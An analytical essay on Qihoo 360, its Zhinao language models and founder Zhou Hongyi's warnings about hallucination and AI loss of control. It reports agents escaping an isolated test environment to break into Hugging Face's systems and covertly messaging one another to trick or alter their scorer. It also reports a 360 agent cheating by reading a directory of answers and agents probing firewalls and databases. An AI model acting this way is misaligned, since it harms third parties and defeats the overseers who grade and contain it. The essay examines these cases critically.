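# Qihoo 360 as a security company in generative AI, and Zhou Hongyi's warnings about AI risk

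## What is Qihoo 360, and how did a security company come to build language models?

Qihoo 360 is a Chinese internet and cybersecurity company based in Beijing. Its formal name is 360 Security Technology, but it is usually called 360. Zhou Hongyi and Qi Xiangdong founded it in 2005, and it became known for its free antivirus software. Since 2023 it has also built large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, and it now sells products for controlling such systems. Over the same period, Zhou, who still runs the company, has publicly warned that AI makes things up and may escape human control.

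### The business

The free antivirus brought in users, and 360 earned money by showing them advertisements. It added a browser, an app store and, in 2012, a search engine that competed with Baidu, China's largest. 360 Security Technology's English-language *Environmental, Social and Governance (ESG) Report* (2025), which covers 2024, lists the search engine, the browser and the antivirus program among the products that still carry the company's advertising.

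三六零 ("three six zero", Qihoo 360's Chinese name) reported revenue of 8.69 billion yuan for 2025 in *2025年年度报告摘要* (2026), the summary of its annual report. About half of that, 4.39 billion, came from internet advertising and services. Security and "other" business, which the accounts combine, brought in 1.45 billion, about a sixth. Most of the rest came from paid internet services and from devices such as cameras. The company made a profit of 263 million yuan in 2025 after losing 1.09 billion in 2024, but only 35 million of that profit remains when one-off items are excluded. For the first half of 2026, 三六零 (2026) reports unaudited figures of 216 million in profit and 4.17 billion in revenue.

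360's shares once traded in New York. In December 2015 the company agreed to a buyout by a group of investors, valued at about $9.3 billion. In February 2018 it returned to the stock market in Shanghai through a company already listed there. That company was formerly named Jiangnan Jiajie Elevator, according to 三六零's *2025年半年度报告* (2025).

Qi Xiangdong, the other founder, now chairs Qi An Xin, a separate security company that grew out of 360's business with corporate customers. English-language reports sometimes confuse the two companies. For example, gmt8press' *In the age of AI, three types of security needs are exploding* (2026) places Qi at Qi An Xin in its headline but at "Qihoo 360 Group" in the body.

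Part of 360's security work is tracing hacking groups that it believes have foreign state support. The security industry calls them advanced persistent threats, or APTs, because they break into a chosen target and stay there quietly for a long time. 360 Security Technology claims to have intercepted more than 1,300 APT attacks on China in 2024, and Quartr's *360 Security Technology (601360) H1 2025 earnings summary* (2025) reports the company's count of 58 groups. Both figures come from 360 and cover only groups based outside China.

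The United States has treated Qihoo 360 as a security risk. In May 2020 the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, so American suppliers need a licence to sell it controlled technology. In October 2022 the Department of Defense added it to a list of "Chinese military companies".

A 2015 dispute is relevant to how far 360's test results can be trusted. Three antivirus testing labs, AV-Comparatives, AV-Test and Virus Bulletin, accused the company of sending them software with an engine from another firm, Bitdefender, while ordinary users got 360's own engine. The company broke off relations with all three labs.

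### Zhou Hongyi

Zhou was born in 1970. In 1998 he founded 3721, a service that sold Chinese-language keywords for reaching websites, and Yahoo bought it in 2004 for $120 million. He ran Yahoo's China operation for a while, then left and started Qihoo. He is chairman and general manager of 360 and controls the company. He owns 5.35 percent of the shares and votes another 47.10 percent on behalf of a holding company that is winding up. His opinions are therefore hard to separate from the company's strategy.

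He also holds two public offices. etnet's *【兩會焦點】周鴻禕：聚焦人工智能「六力模型」建設，推動智能體規模應用* (2026) identifies him as a member of the national committee of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC), a body that advises the government but passes no laws. At its March 2026 session, Zhou asked for a national plan for the computing power that AI agents run on, and for the large-scale use of secure agents, which his company sells.

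The other office dates from November 2024. *360集团创始人周鸿祎：把握六大应用场景 走专业大模型之路*, an interview by 任 and 杨 (2024) for the China Securities Journal, reports that Zhou was elected chair of the first AI committee of the World Internet Conference, the yearly gathering in Wuzhen where China presents its views on internet policy. He was the only businessman to win that rank. The committee works on technical standards and international governance, so Zhou has some part in shaping the rules for a market in which he sells.

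Zhou has become blunt about AI. In 钛媒体's October 2026 interview *周鸿祎谈AI：尽头不是能源，是安全*, he said it is certain that loss of control will occur, meaning that an AI system will act outside the limits its operators set.

### Some terms

A language model is a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It answers a question by generating one piece at a time. What it has learned is stored in its parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training; a "7B" model has seven billion of them. The model produces likely text without checking it against the world, so it sometimes makes fluent statements that are false or unsupported, called hallucinations. An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a mail account, that let it act as well as answer, so its errors can have consequences before anyone has read them.

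After the first round of training, developers train a model further to get the behaviour they want. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts, a scoring system rates them, and training makes attempts like the highly rated ones more likely. 360Zhinao, the developers' account on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes a closely related method for one of 360's small models. The model wrote several answers to each prompt, a second model scored them, and the developers trained the first model to prefer the best answer to the worst. The result depends on how answers are scored. If confident answers score higher than correct ones, the model will learn to sound confident even when it is wrong.

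A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use. DoNews' *周鸿祎*, a running list of headlines about Zhou, gives an example from March 2026: 360 found that the gateway of OpenClaw, a program for running agents, accepted connections without proof of identity, so an outsider could crash the system. OpenClaw's founder confirmed the finding. A guard model, a newer kind of safeguard, checks what goes into and comes out of another model, and blocks or rewrites whatever breaks a rule.

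Securing a computer means stopping an adversary from misusing it. Getting an AI system to behave as its makers intend is a different problem, because there may be no adversary. When a model invents a court ruling, for example, nobody has attacked it and there is no security flaw to fix. The two problems overlap more with agents. In prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in a web page, and an agent that reads the page may carry it out. This is a conventional attack, but it works only because the model fails to distinguish its owner's instructions from a stranger's text.

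### How Zhinao arrived

360 revealed around February 2023 that it was developing something like ChatGPT. Judging from its accounts, it had a commercial reason to hurry, because half its income depends on advertising around products such as search, and a chatbot that answers the question directly leaves less room for ads. On 29 March 2023 the company launched the first version of its general-purpose model, Zhinao, called 360 Smart Brain in English.

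Reports of the model's size differ. 360 Security Technology gives 100 billion parameters in one passage of its English report and "hundreds of billions" in another. In *360 releases Smart Brain*, a June 2023 news report for the Chinese outlet Jiemian, Li gives tens of billions.

Zhinao was not 360's only model, even at the start. A company notice that Fangcloud (2023) published in May describes a "dual engine" of 360GPT, which 360 built in-house, and 360GLM, which it built with Zhipu AI, a Beijing model developer.

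The public test in June was a closed trial that individuals could apply to join. At the launch event, staff had the model produce drawings and video. Zhou had earlier said ChatGPT was two years ahead of Chinese models, but according to Li's report he told the event, "now I want to take back that statement". He said Chinese models had caught up with GPT-3.5 in many respects and were gaining on GPT-4 much faster than he had expected. He supported this with a demonstration but no measurements. 360's shares closed 5.49 percent higher that day. Three years later, in June 2026, he again described a gap. The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos* reports that he put the best Chinese models 20 to 30 percent behind the best Western ones, a figure that is hard to use without knowing what he was measuring.

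On 12 April 2024, 360 released its first open models, which anyone can download and run. They were a 7B base model and three chat versions, and a technical report followed. The 360Zhinao report emphasized the models' context length, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The longest version could handle about 500,000 Chinese characters, which the developers called a record among open Chinese models at the time. In the developers' own comparison of general ability, Zhinao came third of fifteen small models, behind ChatGLM3-6B and InternLM2-7B. Businesses had to apply by email before using the models commercially.

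The second series followed on 18 November 2024, with about three times as much training text (10.1 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, against 3.4 trillion) and free commercial use. In 360's published comparison, the new base model ranked first of seven on the average of the Chinese tests, by 0.16 points, and third on the average of all tests. The developers also placed their long-context versions in the "top tier", but in the table they give as evidence, the version with the longest context came last of five models on two of the five tests. Developers everywhere pick flattering averages, so it is useful to check 360's claims against its tables.

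Zhou told 任 and 杨 that China faced limits on chips and data and did not need to join the race to build ever larger models. He said a company could take a general model with ten billion parameters, or even a few billion, and train it on data from one industry, so that each model solved one specialised problem.

Meanwhile, 360 continued to develop a line of larger models. It released 360gpt2-pro in October 2024 and 360zhinao2-o1, a reasoning model that works through intermediate steps before it answers, in December. 360 Security Technology says the reasoning model searches a tree of possible steps and was trained by reinforcement learning to review and correct its work. SuperCLUE, a Chinese organisation that ranks models, gave it a gold medal. The third open series came out on 14 April 2025 and included a small reasoning model, Zhinao3-7B-O1.5. 奇虎360's *360Zhinao3 (360智脑)* (2025) describes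 the new base model as the previous one, with the same structure, trained on another 700 billion tokens of better text. It also claims that the model ranks first on several tests among models with under ten billion parameters.

Qihoo 360 still uses Zhinao, but in a smaller role than in 2023. In its annual report summary for 2025, 三六零 places the model in its advertising business, where it helps to write advertisements, work out what users want and match advertisements to them. 360's AI search engine relies heavily on other companies' models. One program classifies the user's request, and another picks a model to handle it from more than 50 offered by 16 Chinese providers, including DeepSeek. The newer models on Qihoo 360's Hugging Face account in May 2026 were mostly for image work and retrieval, including one that transfers make-up from one photograph of a face to another. The company has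 shifted its focus to agents. Deep News' *360 Group's 20th Anniversary Celebration* (2025) reports that Zhou announced a strategy with the English name "All in Agent" at the firm's twentieth anniversary on 15 August 2025. In August 2026 he told staff that AI results would count in their managers' yearly assessments.

### One word for security and safety

Chinese uses a single word, *anquan* (安全), for both security and safety. 三六零's annual report summary uses it in both senses in one sentence, which describes the company's strategy as "AI + *anquan*" and its mission as making the AI world "more *anquan* and better". In its English report for 2024, 360 translates the strategy as "AI+Security" and the mission, which did not yet mention AI, as making the world "safer and better".

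The double meaning of *anquan*, "security" and "safety", causes no trouble in ordinary Chinese, but it matters when a company with two decades in security offers to solve AI safety. When 任 and 杨 asked Zhou about the *anquan* challenges of AI, he named software flaws and malicious code, which he would leave to conventional tools, and then voice-cloning fraud and hallucination, for which he proposed using models to control models. The English report also lists hallucination under "security challenges", alongside leaking databases and hijacked agents. In July 2026, 东方财富网's *周鸿祎出席WAIC 2026* (2026) reported that Zhou was attending Shanghai's World Artificial Intelligence Conference as the representative of *anquan* (security) companies and calling there for AI that is *anquan* (safe), trustworthy, reliable and controllable.

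Product names and counts of flaws can mislead in the same way. 360's 安全大模型 is a language model for security work such as analysing attacks, but a translator could easily render the name as "safe large model", wrongly implying that the model itself behaves safely. 三六零 cites a Chinese test of large models on live systems in 2025 that found 281 *anquan* flaws, over 60 percent of them specific to large models. The total doesn't show how many were holes an intruder could use and how many were cases of a model saying what it shouldn't.

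The ambiguity of *anquan* (safety or security) matters most in 360's case for itself. Hu Zhenquan, president of its digital security group, made that case in November 2025, in 环球网's *360胡振泉发布《大模型安全白皮书》* (2025), where he grouped traditional, content, application and "future" *anquan* into one field. He argued that security firms do not understand AI deeply enough and model developers have too little practice against attackers, so the field needs a company with both strengths. This is a fair argument for prompt injection and stolen data, since 360 has spent twenty years dealing with intruders. It is much weaker for a model that hallucinates or an agent that pursues the wrong goal with no attacker involved, because skill at stopping intruders is poor evidence of skill at preventing those failures.

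## What has Zhou said about hallucination, and how have 360's own products coped with it?

Zhou's basic view of hallucination has hardly changed since 2023. He thinks developers can reduce it but never remove it, because it comes from the same source as a model's creativity. But the harm he describes had shifted from wrong answers in 2023 to wrong actions by 2025.

### A defect and a feature

Zhou first showed 360's chatbot in public at a digital security summit on 29 March 2023, stressing that it was only a prototype. Yicai Global's *Chinese Cybersecurity Giant 360 Jumps After Founder Showcases Its Self-Developed ChatGPT-Like Bot* (2023) reports that the chatbot had reasonable abilities but often gave wrong answers.

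Two months later, on 31 May, Zhou told reporters at a product launch that hallucination was the biggest weakness of large models, and that it was both a defect and a characteristic. According to 环球网, he said that a search engine copies knowledge, while a model tries to swallow it whole and loses some of the details. He was happy for a model to write a story in which the Monkey King fights the Japanese superhero Ultraman, but he considered models unfit for now for law, education and medicine. He also claimed that Zhinao could avoid hallucination because it was connected to 360's search engine. His later statements mention only reducing hallucination.

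On 26 June 2023, at a World Internet Conference forum in Qufu, Shandong province, Zhou said companies should treat the model as an assistant or "copilot", with human will playing the key part throughout the decision process, according to 經濟通, a Hong Kong financial news agency. This follows from what he had said in May, because if a model loses details, a person who can check them should decide. It was also a sales argument, since in the same speech he recommended "safe, trustworthy and controllable" models built for a single company or industry, which 360 was developing.

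### The children's watch

In August 2024 a parent in Henan province posted a 360 children's smartwatch's answer to the question of whether Chinese people are the smartest in the world. *Smartwatch insults Chinese as authorities struggle to tame AI* (2024), from the American state broadcaster VOA, quotes the answer, which began "The following is from 360 search". It described Chinese people as having small eyes, small noses and big faces, and said some were smart but the stupid ones were "the stupidest in the world". It also questioned whether China had really invented the compass, gunpowder, paper and printing, and credited Westerners with phones, computers and skyscrapers. VOA dates the post to 22 August, while China Media Project's *China’s AI Hallucination Challenge* (2024), the first English-language report of the case, dates it to 21 August.

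VOA reported that Zhou replied on social media the same day. He said the answer did not come from AI in the strict sense, because the watch had taken it from public websites. He also said 360 had removed the harmful material and was upgrading the watch to an AI version. According to China Media Project, he added that the software dated from May 2022, before ChatGPT, and that even current AI sometimes talks nonsense.

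RADII's *Tech Firm Qihoo 360 Faces Scandal Over Smartwatch’s Racist “AI Hallucination”* reports that Zhou apologised in his statement, that 360 took the watch off the market pending an update, and that its shares fell 3.69 percent the next day. VOA and China Media Project also cover the statement, but RADII, an online magazine about Chinese culture, is the only one of the three to mention an apology.

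Zhou is probably right that the watch did not use a language model, though 360's own marketing gives some reason to doubt him. China Media Project found the watch on sale at the online shop JD.com with "AI voice support", and RADII lists an AI chatbot, AI drawing and AI cartoons among its advertised features. RADII also notes that in 2014 the company first denied and then admitted security flaws in one of its watches. But "AI voice support" could just mean software that recognises speech and passes the question to a search engine. The opening words of the answer also suggest this, and they are the best evidence available, since none of these reports cites an independent examination of the software.

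The OECD's *Chinese Children's AI Watches Spout Offensive and False Content* (2024), an entry in a public monitor of AI harms, classifies the case as an AI incident. The classification doesn't settle the matter either, because the entry's reasoning is marked as AI-generated and the entry repeats the manufacturers' explanation that third-party data was to blame.

If Zhou is right, the watch found a page that somebody had written and passed it on to a child, which is a different failure from hallucination. This is awkward for 360 because Zhou has recommended search as the remedy for hallucination since 2023.

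### From wrong answers to wrong actions

Zhou made his strongest defence of hallucination in Beijing on 9 March 2025, during the annual session of China's parliament and its advisory body. "A model without hallucinations wouldn't be intelligent," he told the state-run Global Times for its article *‘Using AI to secure AI’ in large language model applications* (2025). He argued that the ability to draw unexpected connections, which leads to hallucinations, also helps a model imagine new drug molecules or protein structures. In the same interview he warned that false output could become a security risk if it influenced policymaking, legal interpretation or business decisions.

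Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made much the same argument in 2023. Nautilus' *When AI Hallucinates* (2023) objected that people manage to be creative without getting their facts wrong. Zhou's own examples differ in whether the user is likely to check the output. A chemist who gets an odd molecule from a model will test it, and a bad guess leads to one failed experiment. A lawyer who gets an invented court ruling may see no reason to check it. The model has made something up in both cases, but the harm comes from presenting a guess as an established fact, which isn't what makes a model useful for finding drugs. Zhou's claim holds only if "hallucination" covers every new idea a model produces.

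He therefore also asked regulators, in March, to tolerate certain errors and give companies time to correct them. On 29 May 2025, at an AI forum of China and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation in Tianjin, he called for something like the "safe harbour" of the early internet, according to 古 (2025) in *2025上合组织论坛:周鸿祎提出“以模制模”应对AI安全挑战*. Safe harbour protects a website from liability for what its users post as long as it removes illegal material when told about it. He wanted similar leniency for ordinary errors that arise from the nature of the technology, above a minimum level of safety. The comparison is weak, because a website's users write their own posts, whereas a hallucination comes from the company's own product. If the watch's insult did come from someone else's page, the comparison would fit that case better.

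Zhou also gave his clearest warning about agents in the Tianjin speech. If a model hallucinates or an attacker manipulates it, he said, an agent may send an important email by mistake or halt a production line. He had used nearly the same examples in March to describe cyberattacks on agents. In May he added hallucination as a second cause, so the same damage could happen without an attacker.

Pan Jianfeng, 360's chief scientist, developed the point at a Huawei Cloud conference in 2026. According to 紫牛新闻's *大模型出现幻觉怎么办？360首提智能体安全治理方案* (2026), he called the uncertainty of models "native" and denied that it was an engineering defect. He warned that when several agents work together, one agent's mistake becomes the next one's input and grows along the way. Long tasks look risky even if mistakes don't grow, because an agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time, with independent errors,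 will complete a hundred steps without a mistake only about 37 percent of the time.

At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July, Zhou again linked the growing risk to the shift from models that answer questions to agents that carry out tasks, as 界面's *周鸿祎：AI竞争进入拼落地、拼安全阶段* (2026) reports.

By October 2026 Zhou was less worried about hallucination than about agents that break rules to reach a goal. He told 钛媒体 that a model calculates with probabilities, so its output is partly random, and that we call the randomness hallucination when it turns out badly. He said it is still tolerable for a model to invent facts or data in an article, but an agent's errors do much more damage because it can press buttons and run production lines.

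Zhou is less worried here about hallucinations in text than he used to be. In 2023 he thought models were unfit for law and medicine, and in March 2025 he still considered false legal interpretations a security risk. His earlier caution was sounder, because a doctor or official who believes an invented fact can act on it without an AI agent.

 

The word "random" is also misleading. A model does choose each word partly by chance, and developers can reduce this randomness with a setting called temperature. But where a model has learned too little about a subject, even its most likely answer may be wrong, and it will then repeat the same error every time. HK01's *AI總一本正經「胡說八道」？央視解構AI幻覺根源 附兩招規避技巧* (2026), which relays an explanation by the state broadcaster CCTV, attributes hallucination to obscure, specialised and detailed questions, for which the training text held too few examples. Zhou's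 2023 account, in which the model loses details, fits this explanation better than his 2026 account.

Zhou's two main points have independent support. In *大模型幻觉的表现特征、效应争议及潜在价值*, 喻国明, 金丽萍 and 苏芳 (2026) agree that technical means can hardly eliminate hallucination and that people should tolerate more of it in some uses than in others.

His view of the human role has changed more. In 2023 he wanted people to have the final say throughout. In October 2026 he described an "AI native" business as one where AI completes a whole cycle of work without depending on people. He still advises companies to go slowly by training staff, starting with tools for individual employees, keeping AI out of core production systems at first, and turning to agents for whole workflows after three to six months. But people would now mostly set up the agents and be able to stop them, instead of approving each decision.

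### How the remedies work, and where they fail

360's oldest remedy for hallucination is search. In the usual method, retrieval-augmented generation, software finds passages relevant to the question and gives both to the model, which writes its answer from the passages. CCTV compares this to turning a closed-book exam into an open-book one. In May 2023, Zhou also described using search to check and correct an answer after the model has produced it.

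Some evidence suggests that retrieval should help. 蒋镇辉, 鲁艺, 吴轶凡 and colleagues (2025), in *警惕 AI“信口开河”*, tested 37 Chinese and American models and found them better at staying faithful to supplied material than at getting facts right unaided. Retrieval lets a model draw on supplied text for some of what it would otherwise have to recall. It still fails when the search finds nothing relevant, when the model misreads a passage, or when the page itself is wrong. The watch is a plain example of the last problem, and a model placed between the search engine and the child would have helped only if it had recognised the page as rubbish.

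A company knowledge base works in the same way, but the software searches the organisation's own documents instead of the web. This removes most of the rubbish and suits questions about things such as a firm's contracts or procedures. It doesn't help with questions the documents don't cover, and if a manual is outdated, answers based on it will be too. In March 2025 Zhou pointed out that it also creates a new risk, because someone may get confidential information out of the system just by asking. To prevent that, the software has to check what each user is allowed to see before it retrieves anything.

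Human approval is the only one of these remedies that doesn't rely on the model or its sources being right. For example, an agent drafts an email and a person reads it before it is sent. This works when there are few decisions and the person knows enough to spot an error. If an agent asks for approval hundreds of times a day, people start approving requests without checking them, and checking them all properly uses up the time the agent was supposed to save. Approval makes most sense for actions that nobody can undo.

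Pan added two remedies in 2026. One is a "world cognition model", which uses structured data and rules about a task's setting to predict outcomes and constrain the language model's reasoning. Pan claims that it suppresses hallucination at the root, but 紫牛新闻's report gives no test result for it. The other is a sandbox, a closed environment in which the agent runs while software monitors it for abnormal behaviour and reverses it. A rollback can restore a deleted file but can't recall a sent email. The software must also detect the error, which is hard when an agent appears to behave normally but enters a false, plausible figure. 360 also sells models that check other models.

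### No published error rate

360 does not appear to have published a hallucination rate for any of its products, though two figures in 紫牛新闻's report could be mistaken for one. The first is a range of 22 to 94 percent, which the report cites from Stanford's *AI Index 2026* and which covers the hallucination rates of mainstream models in specialised fields. The second is a rise from 82 to 94 percent in what 360 calls the "safety level" of models such as DeepSeek R1. 360 credits this rise to a system for recognising malicious requests. The figure does not measure how often a model makes false statements to an honest user.

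An older piece of publicity, 环球网's *《人工智能大模型体验报告2.0》发布*, places Zhinao in the first tier of Chinese models after a 500-question test. It calls inaccuracy a fatal flaw for business use and recommends search to fix it, but gives no error rate with or without search.

Such a test would not be difficult. 360 could run questions with known answers through its AI search, with and without retrieval, and have outsiders count the false statements. It would need to test the finished product, because the search engine relies heavily on other companies' models and a score for Zhinao alone would be a poor measure of its accuracy.

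## What has Zhou said about loss of control and AGI, and what does he want done?

In March 2023 Zhou predicted that AI would become conscious within a few versions of GPT, and said in the same post that it was too early to worry. By October 2026 he considered loss of control certain and thought consciousness was irrelevant to it. He has opposed halting development throughout.

### Early predictions

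At the end of March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that studies the risks of technology, published an open letter asking developers to pause work on systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk and the historian Yuval Noah Harari signed it. Zhou replied on the social media site Weibo on 30 March. Jiang's *Qihoo 360 founder says call by tech experts for pause in AI* reports that he predicted GPT-6 to GPT-8 would develop consciousness and might evolve into a new species. He added that nobody had a definitive answer to the security challenges this would bring.

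Zhou rejected the pause anyway. *AI development ‘should not stop’, as new industrial revolution could emerge* (Global Times, 2023) quotes him as saying that "the greatest risk to security is the lack of development". *360 Security Group founders says it's too early to worry about risks* (Liu, 2023) reports that he opposed a pause because the models would start a new industrial revolution and make countries more competitive, and because Chinese companies were still two years behind GPT-4.

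These views are hard to reconcile. If a new species was two to four versions away, China's lag was no reason for calm, because an American system of that kind would affect people in China too. Zhou's reply makes more sense as a statement about national competition. It also came at a good time for 360, which had shown its own chatbot the day before. Yicai Global reports that the company's shares rose by the daily limit of 10 percent on 30 March before closing 2.4 percent higher. But self-interest doesn't fully explain his answer, because a pause on systems beyond GPT-4 would not have affected a company two years behind and might have helped it catch up.

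Zhou set out the risks more carefully that autumn at a national academic conference on computer security. Sina Science and Technology News reported on 13 October 2023 that he sorted them by time. The short-term risks come from the models themselves and include network attacks, data leaks and harmful output. In the medium term, people misuse models, for example by faking a face or voice to commit fraud. In the long term, a more powerful AI threatens human survival.

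He presented this scheme together with 360's products, which dealt mainly with the short term. They included content filters, data protection and a small model that supervises a large one, and none had an obvious bearing on human survival. He also announced a framework for agents that was supposed to give models new abilities while limiting what they could do, to keep them "controllable". Three years later, agents were his main reason for expecting loss of control.

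The order of the stages was doubtful from the start. Zhou had put fraud with fake faces and voices in the medium term, yet he described it as increasingly common in 2023. The long-term stage also no longer covered everything he feared from powerful systems once he began to treat an AI that escapes its limits as a present danger.

In February 2024, when OpenAI presented its video generator Sora, Zhou posted on Weibo that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might be one or two years away instead of ten or twenty. AGI usually means a system that can match people at most intellectual work, but there is no agreed test for it.

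It is hard to say whether Zhou's Sora forecast came true. In October 2026 he complained that American companies had announced AGI by lowering the standard from an AI as brilliant as Einstein to an AI agent that outperforms an ordinary person. His forecast may look reasonable by the lower standard, but it failed by the higher one, which he seems to prefer.

### The warnings of 2026

In March 2026 Zhou listed poorly aligned values among AI's own security problems, alongside software flaws. He told 马俊 (2026), in *智能体或改变网络安全格局*, an interview for the newspaper 环球时报, that an agent's mistakes could reach the physical world through cars, robots and drones. He also thought people might eventually let AI write, manage and maintain all computer code, which would create a new danger because the code would contain flaws that no person understood.

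In July, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Zhou called this a watershed for AI safety, according to 新浪网's *周鸿祎解读Open AI智能体逃逸* (2026). He thought the agents had no malice or self-awareness and had gone out of control because they were pursuing a goal, and he rejected the popular reading that an AI had woken up and rebelled. He expected more such incidents if the industry kept loosening its safety limits while it raced ahead.

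The same article then advertises 360. It cites unnamed industry analysts who argue that only a company with experience in both AI and security can handle such agents, and the next paragraph presents 360 as that company. 360's Hu Zhenquan had made the same argument in 2025.

Zhou gave the fullest version of his argument in an interview 钛媒体 published on 14 October. He said that loss of control is certain and that the only question is how much harm it will do. He compared it to keeping an animal: if a mouse gets out, you have lost a mouse, but if a tiger gets out, you are in danger.

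A later 新浪财经 article, *周鸿祎说AI来不及踩刹车，人类真能hold住AI吗？* (2026), dated 12 November, attributes to Zhou a warning that people may have no time to brake because agents work faster than any human approval process. According to a notice at the end, AI generated the article from public information. The article names no speech or interview, so it is poor evidence that Zhou had said anything new.

### Why he thinks AI has become dangerous

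In his October argument, Zhou first lists four developments that he says have together made AI capable of great damage. He then explains why it would cause damage that nobody ordered.

Zhou's first concern is the move from models to agents. Companies, factories and cities have connected their systems to software that agents can operate, so a mistake can have physical effects. He is largely right, because the same model is more dangerous when its operator gives it a network connection, an account and permission to act.

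Zhou also says that AI can find vulnerabilities by itself. He cites Mythos, Anthropic's restricted model, and says such systems find flaws faster than people do, at low cost, and find some that people cannot. This matters because an attacker first needs a way in, and an agent that can program can easily write the code to exploit a flaw.

Recent incidents support part of this. The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026) reports that three Anthropic models hacked into three other organisations during testing, which Anthropic disclosed in July, just after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. These incidents are better evidence that AI can attack than that it can find flaws that human experts miss, since intruders often use known flaws or weak passwords. Qi An Xin, the security company run by 360's other founder, also claims that advanced models can find and exploit flaws in hours instead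 of months, according to The Standard's *Premier Li urges 'people-centric' AI at Wuzhen summit amid tech breakthroughs* (2026). Like 360, it sells defences against such attacks.

Zhou then argues that attack skill can be copied, because developers can distil the experience of human hackers into an agent and run as many copies as their computers allow. A human hacker who scores 100 out of 100 is rare, he says, but anyone with the agent can make a thousand hackers that score 80 and work around the clock. He concludes that people will not be able to resist such attacks.

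Hacking agents can be copied, but a thousand moderately skilled hackers are not equivalent to one brilliant hacker. Copies of one agent tend to have the same blind spots, so if one lacks the skill to break into a well-built system, the others will probably fail too. The copies are far more useful against a thousand different targets, because some of those will be poorly secured. Easy copying should therefore lead to many more attacks, with the most damage to organisations with weak defences.

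Defenders can copy their agents as well, as Zhou told 马俊 in March. He said that if AI found and fixed half the flaws in a program and could not find the rest, hackers might not find them either, and cybersecurity would look completely different. This forecast is more hopeful than the one he gave in October, though in both, defenders will need AI.

The last of the four developments is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. Zhou compares it to a virus that evolves each time doctors introduce a new drug. He says AI may evolve in a good or bad direction, but in either case faster than people can understand or control it.

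Self-improvement is the least certain part of Zhou's argument, and he partly admits it. He says nobody has a mature method for it yet, and he relies on what OpenAI and Anthropic report about their internal work. Earlier in the interview, he suggested that American companies had promoted the idea in response to Chinese competition. He may be right that they are exaggerating something real, but then their claims are a weak basis for calling the danger certain.

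Wang Xingxing, the founder of the robot maker Unitree, has since made a stronger claim. He said at the Wuzhen internet conference on 4 November that some leading model companies already run a closed loop, in which a model produces its own data and trains itself while people only score the results. 浙江日报's *AI，让人类更轻松更安全* (2026), which reports the speech, names none of these companies. Even in Wang's description, people still decide what counts as a good result. A virus has no such supervisor, so Zhou's comparison is misleading. The loop could still run too fast for people to notice that they are rewarding the wrong thing.

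### Why an agent would break its limits

Zhou says criminals may misuse AI, or it may make random mistakes, such as hallucinations. His main worry is an agent that breaks a rule while working properly towards its goal.

Zhou says that developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at a task, and that an agent needs a goal to be useful. When the goal is strong enough, he argues, the agent's drive to complete it overrides the moral training that developers add later. He compares this training to the compulsory politics classes in Chinese schools. Even a harmless task may take ten steps, one of which may conflict with human interests. He concludes that every model trained today tends to use any means to reach its goal.

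None of this requires consciousness. A chess program has no feelings about its opponent, but it still captures pieces when that helps it win. Zhou now calls it a misconception that a machine must be conscious to harm people. This is a clear improvement on his 2023 account, in which the danger seemed to depend on AI becoming a conscious new species.

Others with no connection to 360's products have reached the same view. Zhang Hongjiang, a visiting professor at Tsinghua University, told a Singapore forum in September that a model can do damage without malice to complete a task, and he counted the Hugging Face break-in as such a case. 联合早报's *AI失控风险浮现* (2026) reports that he found the case shocking because the agents had gone beyond the limits people had set.

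The best public evidence comes from an investigation of that break-in by METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI risk. 联合早报's *AI会否失控毁灭人类？* (2026) reports that when the agents got stuck on hard problems, they exchanged information through an unapproved message channel. They worked together on ways to trick or alter the program that scored them, and the attack grew out of this. METR's own report, published in August 2026, counted about 700 participants among some 1,200 agents.

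This fits Zhou's explanation well in that the agents pursued the score instead of the work it was meant to measure. It is weaker evidence that a strong goal overrides moral training because, as Zhou notes, the agents in these American tests had orders to attack mock targets. Their error was attacking real systems instead. They may have known that those systems were off limits, or they may never have learned where the limit was.

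Better training may teach a model a rule it hasn't learned, but if a goal can override any rule the model has learned, operators need controls outside the model, such as restricted accounts and a network it can't leave. The July agents got past controls of this kind too, so neither remedy is enough alone.

Zhou's claim about "every" model also goes too far. About 500 of the agents in METR's count did not join the attack. Some may have had no occasion to, but the number is a reason to ask how often agents behave this way and under what conditions.

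Zhou's illustrations are dramatic but provide little evidence. He compares an agent to respectable people in a disaster film who start looting when the food runs out. Those people fear starving, but his argument doesn't require an AI to fear anything. He also cites a science-fiction story, similar to philosophers' paper-clip example, in which an AI told to make ballpoint pens uses up its resources and decides to wipe out its human competitors. The story shows how a harmless goal can have terrible consequences if a powerful enough system pursues it without limit, but it can't show that real agents pursue goals that way.

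Zhou mentioned a news report he had read the day before about a "pain vector". He said insults could push a model into such extreme distress that its restraints vanished. He didn't name the research. This would be a different mechanism from the one he had just described, in which an agent breaks rules because it is pursuing a goal.

### Two tests inside 360

To support his argument, Zhou told 钛媒体 about an internal safety test at his company in which an agent discovered that another directory on the hard disk contained the answers. He said an agent in that situation will certainly look for the answers first and cheat, because like people it prefers to save effort.

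The story is plausible, since it resembles what OpenAI's agents did on a larger scale. But Zhou did not name the model, give the number of attempts or quote the instructions. The instructions matter most. If the agent had been clearly told to solve the problems itself, it broke a rule by opening the other directory. But if nobody had told it to stay out, opening the directory was a sensible way to finish the job, and whoever left the answers there was at fault.

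360 could easily test this anecdote by giving several models the same problems with the answers in a nearby folder, forbidding them to open the folder in half of the runs, and comparing how often they opened it with and without the ban. If they opened it much less often under the ban, that would suggest that the agents mostly lacked instructions. If the ban made little difference, Zhou's view that goals override rules would have much stronger support.

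His other example is the agent program OpenClaw. The interviewer had heard that an experiment with it nearly brought the company down. Zhou didn't confirm that, but he said that once OpenClaw was on the internal network, agents probed firewalls and tried to operate databases. He thought they were probably doing this to achieve some other goal. He blamed the program's design, which lets an agent download any software, use any permission and write any tool it lacks.

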